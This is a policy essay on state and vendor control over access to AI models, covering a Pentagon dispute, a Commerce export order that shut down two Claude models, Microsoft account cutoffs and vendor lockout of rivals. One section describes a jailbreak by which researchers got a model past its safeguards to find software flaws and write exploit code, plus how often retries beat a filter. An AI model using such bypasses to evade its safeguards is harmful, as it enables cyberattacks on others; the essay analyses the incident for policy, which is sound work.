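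The government's and Anthropic's arguments conflict less than the rhetoric suggests. The government's reasoning supports roughly what the D.C. Circuit left in place, a Pentagon supply chain without Claude. Anthropic's reasoning is strongest against the measures Lin struck down, the boycott and the government-wide ban. The case is less clear-cut for the exclusion of subcontractors and the public label of "risk", which damages a company even in markets where the Pentagon buys nothing. Whether Hegseth's use of the designation was capture, meaning the use of a control for purposes outside its rules, depends on which court understood his motives correctly. Lin's evidence about them is more detailed.

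The people the two limits were meant to protect had no part in the negotiation or in either lawsuit. An American whose messages Claude Gov had sorted would have no way of knowing it, and Anthropic could not tell her, because it cannot see the prompts. She would have to depend on someone inside the Pentagon or one of its contractors who knew the contract's terms and was willing to report a breach. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, sorting her messages might not breach the contract.

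## The 18-day shutdown of Claude Fable 5 by export order

On 12 June 2026, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were still in court, the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep foreign nationals off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night. Commerce lifted the order 18 days later, after Anthropic had trained a new filter and made promises about future releases. Unlike the Pentagon dispute, which was about the terms on which the Pentagon itself would use a model, the Commerce order restricted other people's access.

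### From release to restoration

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable to the public with strict safeguards, and released Mythos with fewer safeguards to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing. A *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards, could therefore in principle give any Fable user the hacking skill that Anthropic had reserved for its partners.

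Amazon researchers found a jailbreak within days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says their prompts got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), relying on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials. The officials decided to restrict the models, and President Trump approved.

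Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes from it. The letter required Anthropic to have a licence to provide either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

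The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners in the United States, such as a French engineer on a work visa in Seattle. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests in passing that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown did make the order more visible, but a company facing prosecution had little reason to try a partial block.

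On 26 June Lutnick let the organisations on an attached list use Mythos again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. He kept the controls on Fable and, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

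Customers had no warning. Anthropic's other models kept working, so a firm that had built on Fable could switch to an older Claude the same evening if its software still worked with that model. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that one customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Axios described uncertainty among America's allies, whose cyber defences had lost a tool. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but under the letter's wording its British staff also needed a licence.

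### A licence requirement by letter

Exporters usually learn from published rules and lists which goods need a licence. In an "is informed" letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency inside Commerce, privately tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence, and the requirement takes effect immediately. Commerce has fairly often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about sales to particular buyers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, but no letter before Anthropic's had covered all foreigners worldwide.

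Lutnick cited two provisions, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The first is section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations. As published by BIS, it lets the agency require a licence "by specific notice" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. These are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and countries under heavier sanctions, such as Iran and North Korea. The section does not require BIS to give advance notice or reasons. Officials must also presume that they will refuse any licence application, including one from Anthropic.

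An ordinary user, such as an accountant in Canada, is not a spy for the Chinese military. Commerce could answer that the rule also covers "diversion", and that any user could pass on the model's output. But on that reading, a single letter could cover exports of almost any item to every country, and the rule's list of countries would limit very little.

The second provision, section 4817 of title 50 of the United States Code, allows "interim controls" on emerging technology, such as informing a person that he needs a licence. U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* applies these controls to technology that the government has already identified through a process that involves several departments and a public comment period. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked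 Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no review across departments and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). His answer is consistent with section 744.22, which mentions no other department, but is harder to reconcile with the identification process in section 4817.

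Anthropic had few ways to contest the order. When an American agency acts unreasonably, those affected can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts export controls from that act, including its sections on court review. In 1991 ACUS, a federal body that advises on administrative procedure, called the same exemption in an earlier export law unnecessary and urged Congress to repeal it. A company can still argue that the Commerce Secretary went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. Legion sued to have the order struck down, arguing among other things that the Secretary had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

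BIS's regulation *Appeals and Judicial Review* also gives a company 45 days to file an internal appeal with the under secretary, whose decision is final. To grant an appeal from Anthropic, Under Secretary Kessler would have had to overrule his own superior. The order stays in force during an appeal unless the under secretary suspends it. He must give written reasons when he decides the appeal, and the rules don't entitle the company to any before then.

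### Is answering a prompt an export?

Fable is a hosted model, and it is far from clear that answering a foreign user's prompt counts as an export.

For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce relied on the *deemed export* rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. This rule plainly covers a foreign Anthropic employee who handles the weights. The Harvard essay gives reasons to doubt that it covers customers, who never see Fable's weights, design or code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing about how the technology works. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

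Commerce would most likely point to *distillation*, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of this. In response, the essay compares distillation to what can be done with ordinary software. Programmers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule excludes that version.

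Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes a different argument the government could make. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a hacking tool might itself be an export, which could justify controls on some answers. But Lutnick's letter covered all answers, including help with a cover letter, so Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous ones. Rozenshtein also points out that in January the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that House members doubted existing law covered it.

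Two later Commerce actions leave the question open. Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026) describes how BIS settled with Lambda Research for $2 million in October, partly over automatic software updates for customers on a restricted list. But those customers received the software itself. A November rule on Chinese firms that rent computing power abroad requires licences for the chips, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

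American sanctions law forbids the president to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films. Section 4817 also bars the Secretary from using that section to control anything the sanctions law protects in this way, although the Harvard essay says that export regulations have no such limit. Legion argues that the ban on Fable violated this protection. Here too, there is little guidance on whether a model or its answers count as informational material.

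If Commerce's reading of the law is right, the United States can now cut other countries off from hosted models, whereas Farrell and Newman found that it could not cut them off from the internet. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, since officials track goods by serial number and inspect inventories. A hosted model does have a chokepoint, because the supplier controls the service. Commerce used it to cut off access in an evening, but had no way to cut off only foreigners.

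### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Anthropic says its tests showed the jailbreak was minor. Less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. All eight models Anthropic tested could write the one piece of exploit code, even the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had obvious reasons to want this result, since it had just lost its best product and had filed for a stock-market listing weeks earlier, with its latest valuation above $900 billion.

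Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and has advised the American government on export controls, read the Amazon report and agreed with Anthropic. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had used publicly known flaws and code they had planted flaws in, and had found nothing new in real software. She thought the government had misread the report. Defenders search for bugs the same way, she said, and blocking the technique would make the model worse at defence. She has no evident stake in the outcome, though Anthropic showed her the report.

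Officials described something much worse. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports their claim that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, spoke of "the operability of a cyber weapon". Neither account included test results.

Both sides may have concluded too much from Amazon's experiment. A test that eight other models can pass is too easy to show how strong a ninth is. Amazon showed that someone could get past Fable's filter, and Anthropic showed that the output was ordinary. Neither result shows what would have happened if someone had used the same prompts on a hard target with no known flaws, which is what an attacker would try. Anthropic says that the technique unlocked only one kind of borderline behaviour and exposed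 no ability unique to Mythos. If so, the order was a large overreaction, but outsiders would need to see the harder test to be sure.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, seems best placed to judge whether the order was technically justified. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risk, and he pointed to CAISI when asked who had done the analysis. If CAISI thought that well of the old safeguards before 12 June, the order is hard to explain on technical grounds. But CAISI may have tested them only afterwards, or thought that even strong safeguards were too weak for this model. Anthropic's one-sentence summary, published on the day Commerce lifted the controls,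 does not give enough detail to tell which explanation is right.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new safety classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. (The trade site CyberScoop gives 99.9% in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, but that figure does not appear in Anthropic's post.) If the classifier blocked 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried a hundred times would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker needs, and it also watches for patterns of misuse.

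When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code. So for the requests that alarmed the government, the remedy mostly changes which model replies, unless Opus's own safeguards block them. The remedy makes sense if the government was worried about what Fable might do on harder tasks, but it makes very little sense as a response to the contents of the Amazon report.

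Anthropic had already set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. It says the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging work more often, but gives no figure for these false alarms. Moussouris had predicted roughly this tradeoff.

### "Recklessness" and Amazon's part in the affair

A senior official also told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls. He said the company had dismissed the government's concerns and had claimed that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. According to the source, officials gave no details in the first call and asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

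Sacks says Anthropic refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The source says the company never refused to fix anything. Both could be true if Anthropic offered to look into the flaw but would not withdraw a product used by millions on the basis of a phone call. The witnesses to the details are anonymous and belong to one side or the other.

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells access to Claude through its own cloud. It is also a Glasswing partner and is now helping to write the standard for judging jailbreaks. Amazon stood to lose money if Fable disappeared, so it is less likely to have exaggerated the danger to hurt Anthropic. But it would also have faced blame if someone had launched an attack from a model on its cloud, and it sells a great deal to the government it was warning. Amazon has said only that governments often ask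 its advice about security and that it does not discuss the details. Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had contacted the White House.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed on what makes a jailbreak serious enough to withdraw a model. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic is drafting a scale that scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

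- *Capability gain:* how far it takes a user beyond tools that are already easy to get, including weaker models.
- *Breadth:* how many different kinds of attack the same technique works for.
- *Ease of weaponisation:* how much skill and how many attempts an attack requires.
- *Discoverability:* how easily someone can learn the technique.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first two. The officials who spoke to Fox Business would presumably have scored it high on both, so with a shared scale the two sides could at least have seen which fact they disagreed about.

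The draft has no published thresholds or weights, and it does not specify who scores a jailbreak when the company and the government disagree. The first criterion measures danger against what other tools can do, so a jailbreak counts as less severe whenever a rival releases a stronger model, even though an attacker can do as much harm with it as before. This comparison is reasonable for deciding whether to withdraw one product, but it is a poor guide to whether the whole industry is moving too fast.

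### What Anthropic promised

On 2 June, ten days before the export order, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to S&P Global, agencies were to set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release and agree on "trusted partners" for early access. Several sources told Fox Business that officials had informed Anthropic its new release would be the first test of this approach.

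Anthropic's commitments by the end of June went further than repairing one filter. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentions a promise to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models. His letter of 30 June, as reported by Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, adds that Anthropic will look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the models, and work with the government on how it releases future ones. Commerce may bring the controls back if Anthropic fails to do so or if circumstances change. In its own post, Anthropic also promised:

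- early access for designated agencies to important new models and their safeguards, with its own staff on hand to help with the testing;
- prompt warning of significant jailbreaks, and a look at its threat reports before publication;
- research teams and a "significant" amount of computing power for the government's work on AI security;
- help with a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Some of this continues nearly two years of joint testing, and Anthropic does not separate the old from the new.

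A promise about future models cannot reduce the risk that Fable will reach Russian military intelligence, which is the main reason to think that Commerce used an emergency power to bargain. The first letter also included no test that Anthropic could pass to have the controls removed. CyberScoop reported that Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, called the affair an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Lutnick could answer that the supplier's promises are relevant because the risk of diversion depends partly on whether it will report trouble. The promises also suited Anthropic fairly well, since Amodei had argued in an essay days before the order that the government should be able to block dangerous models, though with safeguards against favouritism.

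Rozenshtein raises the possibility that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. It reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities, and Hegseth celebrated the order. But OpenAI was under pressure too. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, and it said such reviews were not sustainable. This looks more like a general effort to gain a say over releases than a campaign against one company. Kessler nearly said as much in July, when a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory cooperate with a voluntary scheme. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

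The government also kept informal control over access after its formal control ended. On 30 June Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos to anyone, yet it wrote that it was still coordinating with the government over access for its remaining partners, including foreign ones. An understanding between a company and officials who can send another letter is much harder to challenge than an order, which a court can review, at least in principle.

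### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has a comparable legal power. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may ask the supplier of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

| | Commerce's order | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unacceptable risk that the item reaches certain countries' military intelligence | The measure is "necessary and appropriate"; for demands to reduce a risk, an evaluation must first raise serious and substantiated concern about large-scale harm in the EU |
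| Hearing beforehand | None | Normally at least ten working days to respond; in urgent cases the hearing can come afterwards |
| Reasons | None until the agency decides an appeal | Given with the decision |
| Penalty | Criminal and civil | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Reach | Foreign persons everywhere | The EU market |

The Commission could use these powers only from 2 August 2026, a month after Fable's return. They are broader than they may seem, because the act sets no separate threshold of danger for a recall. The Commission's AI Office can also open a "structured dialogue" with a supplier. If the supplier offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, but it has to do so in a formal decision, which the supplier can challenge in the EU's courts.

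Ten working days from 12 June would have ended on 26 June, the day Lutnick began to relent. An ordinary European hearing would have let Anthropic show officials its tests of other models and retrain its classifier while Fable was still running, and the shutdown might never have happened. But if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, attackers would also have had those two weeks to use it, and the Commission would probably have used its exception for urgent cases.

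## Companies that cut off customers: Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI

A supplier rarely needs a government order to drop a customer, because its contract usually allows this. In 2025 a court official, an oil refiner and a military unit each lost Microsoft services, for different reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly turned companies away because of who owned them or was about to buy them.

### A prosecutor, a refinery and a military unit

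On 6 February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions against the International Criminal Court (ICC), the war-crimes court in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The order barred American companies from providing services to the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (*Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*, 2025). Khan also lost the use of his bank accounts in Britain.

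Microsoft (2025) answered that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC, but said it had been in touch with the court since February, throughout the process that ended in "the disconnection of its sanctioned official". In the New York Times, Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported that Microsoft had suspended the account in consultation with the court. But Microsoft later told a committee of the British Parliament that "it was the ICC's decision to terminate", as quoted in Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. The company afterwards apologised for this testimony and asked the committee to correct the record.

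Most of this is consistent, since the court kept its services while Khan lost his. It is unclear who disabled his account, because the court's own administrators could have done it as easily as Microsoft. It is also unclear whether anyone had to. When Trump sanctioned four of the court's judges in June, Microsoft told the New York Times that it had changed its policy and that the judges had kept their email. These sanctions were of the same kind as Khan's, so Microsoft apparently had more freedom to refuse in his case than it used. Microsoft could argue that it supplies the court, which pays for the accounts, rather than the individual judges.

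On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner about 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Four days later Nayara's staff lost access to their Microsoft email and Teams, a chat and meeting program, without warning by Nayara's account. Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned Nayara, but Microsoft does a great deal of business in Europe and has to obey European law there. Nayara complained that Microsoft had locked it out of its own data even though it had paid for its licences in full. It moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider, and sued in the Delhi High Court on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the court had ruled on the merits.

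The EU had not lifted its sanctions between 22 and 30 July, so Microsoft had evidently changed its interpretation of them. For that week, it had in effect enforced its first interpretation in a country where the sanctions did not apply.

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military eavesdropping agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company announced a review on 15 August and hired the American law firm Covington & Burling to establish the facts.

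Microsoft also promises its customers that it won't read their data, so the investigators never opened the recordings. They relied on Microsoft's financial records, internal documents and messages. Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that this evidence supported parts of The Guardian's story, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions and continued its other work for the ministry.

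Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* adds that the ministry had a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. Smith's message came fifty days after the article. By then, the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud, according to press reports that Microsoft cites. The Guardian reported that the competing cloud was Amazon's.

This was a check on a powerful customer, though a weak one. Microsoft applied a published rule, against its commercial interest, to an agency that the people in the recordings could not have challenged. But as far as outsiders know, this did not lead to the deletion of a single recording. Microsoft also needed outsiders to tell it what was happening. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources "had information we could not access". Anthropic had the same difficulty with Claude Gov. Microsoft has since opened a channel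 for employees to report such concerns anonymously, and promised to review national-security contracts more closely before signing them. It had fired several employees that August after protests at its headquarters over its Israeli contracts, so some employees may hesitate to use the channel.

The location of the machines made little difference in these disputes. Microsoft could disable storage in the Netherlands for a customer in Israel, and the ICC is also based in the Netherlands. In February 2026 a British MP, Charlie Maynard, asked Microsoft's Hugh Milward how worried Britain should be about having the company embedded in its government. According to the transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026), Milward replied that the infrastructure it builds in Britain "is not on wheels". That is a good answer to the fear that Microsoft will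 stop investing, but it does little to address the fear that someone in Washington will get Microsoft to close an account.

### Customers who get a new owner

Model makers have cut off customers that may be competitors, or may soon be owned by one, because a competitor can learn from a model's answers. This concern hardly arises with email.

In June 2025, amid press reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, which makes an AI tool for programmers, Anthropic withdrew nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said he had received less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing power and preferred to use it for lasting customers. Windsurf bought what Claude capacity it could from other hosts, let users connect their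 own Anthropic accounts and steered them towards Google's Gemini. OpenAI's deal fell through in July. Google then hired Mohan, another start-up called Cognition bought what was left of Windsurf, and Windsurf regained access to Claude.

Two months after it restricted Windsurf's access to Claude, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access. AI Central's *Access Revoked* says that OpenAI's staff had used Claude for internal benchmarking before a big launch, and that Anthropic was enforcing its ban on using Claude to build competing systems, as it had with Windsurf. That explanation fits OpenAI better than Windsurf, because nobody had accused Windsurf of breaking a rule and the purchase that made it a risk never took place.

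Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China and some other countries. In September 2025 it extended the ban to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those countries. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such firms to share data with the intelligence services, and that they could use subsidiaries abroad to access Claude and train rival models on its answers. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost Anthropic low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

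A rule based on ownership is easy to state and fairly hard to dispute, because it doesn't depend on how the customer behaves. For the same reason, it also cuts off customers who do nothing harmful. A Singapore shipping firm with a 60% Chinese shareholder loses Claude even if it only used it to translate invoices, while under the same rule a firm with a 40% Chinese shareholder may keep access and pass on anything it gets. The rule also depends on the supplier knowing who owns its customers, but shareholders can hide behind other companies and intermediaries can resell access. The Commerce Department's later order on Fable had the same weakness on a much larger scale.

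### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a program in which developers write software with the help of an AI model of their choice. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed his AI company xAI in February 2026 and completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August for $60 billion in shares. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, which it had done for nearly four years.

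In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated 28 August, OpenAI proposed to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November and ruled out supplying new models in the meantime. OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and Musk had admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* explains that the admission concerned xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models. OpenAI added that it felt greater responsibility for its next model, Astra, whose hacking skills had worried it all summer.

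Both grounds concern other Musk companies. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of anything, but predicted what Cursor's new owner would do. The prediction was plausible, since Cursor and SpaceX's AI arm had already released a model together, Grok 4.5, in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). OpenAI also had more self-interested reasons to act, as Musk had spent the year fighting it in court and SpaceX was now selling a rival to OpenAI's coding products.

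OpenAI's contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract allowed, which came to 76 days. Its proposed cutoff date is exactly 90 days after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, so the clause probably allowed 90 days from then. Using such a clause is not capture, because the clause requires no misconduct. A customer who signs one accepts that its supplier may leave if the customer is sold.

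Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, put OpenAI's share at about 5%. Engadget took this to mean customers, while The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* and others took it to mean traffic. Truell had every reason to make the harm from the cut-off sound small, and even 5% is a lot of people in a business with yearly revenue of around $4 billion. Anthropic immediately promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, and Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less".

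OpenAI extended the access past 12 November without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the product Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* mentions stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, and says that neither side disclosed the financial terms.

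Nobody outside the two companies can say which side gave way. OpenAI credits "important technical progress", which might mean a way of detecting distillation, but it has not explained what the protections are. Clubic repeats TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wants revenue before it sells shares to the public, that SpaceX did not want to damage a product it had just paid $60 billion for, and that SpaceX might like OpenAI as a tenant in its data centres. Anthropic reportedly already pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. If so, Anthropic and SpaceX supply each other, and each could hurt the other badly. This mutual dependence may protect Claude's place in the product better than a contract would.

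Only OpenAI's refusal to supply new models took effect. Astra began to reach customers in September, but Cursor's users apparently had to wait until December to get it through their subscriptions, which is a long delay in this market. Anthropic could also withhold new models from the Pentagon.

### Several suppliers and portable code

Cursor's customers never depended entirely on OpenAI, because they could switch to other companies' models within the same program. Those who wanted OpenAI's models could also get them without going through SpaceX. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* describes how developers could enter an *API key*, a password that links a program to their own paid account with OpenAI. The key would have worked for chat and for agents that carry out tasks in the editor, but not for autocompletion, agents running in the cloud or automated jobs, because these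 depend on Cursor's own connection. Developers could also install OpenAI's coding extension in the editor.

*OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that a developer whose prompts, project rules, tests and tools work only with one model through one platform has "a chain of dependencies" rather than a portable system. Portability mostly takes routine work done in advance. A hospital that wants to be able to leave its supplier has to keep its system prompts and test cases in its own files, route every request through one piece of code that it controls, and run the tests on a second model every few months. This preparation shortens the time needed to qualify a replacement model.

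The hospital can't move a model that a supplier has fine-tuned for it, because the model stays on the supplier's machines. When OpenAI retires a model, usually on six months' notice, the fine-tuned versions stop working the same day, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026*. The letters used for the fine-tuning are worth keeping, since the hospital can train another model on them.

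A second supplier helps only if it would not cut the customer off for the same reason as the first. Khan needed a supplier outside the United States to escape American sanctions, so moving from Microsoft to Google would not have helped. Nayara likewise needed one outside the reach of the EU. A company bought by a Chinese group would lose Claude and could well lose other American models soon afterwards, even if it had contracts for several of them.

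European institutions have begun to look for such companies. In October 2025 the ICC said it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a set of open-source programs assembled by a German state-owned company. The same month, the German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software. The mail migration alone took about six months. Email and word processing software is relatively easy to replace because the formats are old and many programs can read them. Europe has fewer replacements for the large clouds, and a European host that runs an American company's model still depends on that company.

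### Models that nobody can take back

Open weights offer the most complete protection against a cut-off, and Cursor has used them. It built Composer 2, released in March 2026, through extensive further training of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Cursor acknowledged this only after users spotted the Kimi name. Moonshot could withhold its next model or release it on harsher terms, but it has no technical way to switch off Cursor's copy of K2.5.

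Running such a model takes hardware that most hospitals would have to rent, which would make them dependent on a new supplier. Kimi K2.5, for example, has about a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes when stored at four bits each. A hospital would need at least seven accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them. Developers of open models also rely on suppliers for computing power. Reflection, an American start-up that builds open models, agreed to pay SpaceX's AI arm $150 million a month for chips until 2029, but either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice after the first three months, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026).

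Open models also lag somewhat behind closed ones. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models took about three months on average to match the best closed model's score on an index of many benchmarks. That estimate is more than a year old, and benchmarks probably understate the lag, because developers of open models have good reasons to train for the tests that everyone looks at. Even a year's lag might not matter for summarising discharge notes, but it might matter a great deal for finding flaws in software before an attacker does.

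The drawback of this independence is that nobody can later withdraw or correct the weights. If Moonshot learned that its model gave dangerous advice on insulin, it could publish a better version, but it could not make anyone install it or even find out who was still using the old one. A supplier of a hosted model can fix such an error for every user in an afternoon. Hosting also lets a supplier respond to abuse. Microsoft could disable Unit 8200's subscriptions because the unit rented Microsoft's services. If the unit had run an open-weight model and stored its data on its own machines, no company could have cut it off after The Guardian's article.

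This drawback is greater when the lag between closed and open models is short. If open models still follow the best closed ones by some months, whatever a government or supplier withholds today will soon be permanently available to everyone, and a measure like the export order on Fable only delays this briefly. Defenders can use the delay to repair their software, but that is a much smaller benefit than keeping a capability from dangerous people.

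### When the law obliges a supplier to supply

In most rich countries, an electricity company cannot refuse to supply a home because it dislikes the new owner. AI companies have no comparable duty to provide access to their models, though customers have some narrower legal protections, mainly in Europe.

| Rule | What it gives the customer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU Data Act, switching rules | A right to leave a cloud supplier on at most two months' notice and take its data along | Cases in which the supplier leaves |
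| EU Data Act, unfair terms | A presumption against imposed terms that allow termination at unreasonably short notice without serious grounds | Negotiated terms, and terms that do not concern data |
| EU competition law | A claim against a dominant company that refuses to supply without good reason | Companies that are not dominant |
| American antitrust law | A claim against a monopolist in exceptional cases | Nearly every refusal |

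The switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025. Once the customer's notice has run out, the supplier normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically impossible. The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. Suppliers may charge only their own costs for the move, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for it at all. The act was written with cloud computing in mind, but it probably covers hosted models too, as software supplied over a network. A departing customer may take its data and settings but not the supplier's trade secrets, so the hospital would presumably get its discharge letters back but not the model trained on them.

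These rules would help the ICC leave Microsoft, but they would not have kept Khan's account open. As Constantin observes of the Cursor affair, they protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider cuts them off. The article on unfair terms comes closer to protecting customers who are cut off. Under it, whether notice is too short depends partly on whether the customer could reasonably switch to a comparable alternative, which is the right test for Windsurf's five days' notice. But a court would first have to accept that the right to cancel a model contract is a term about data.

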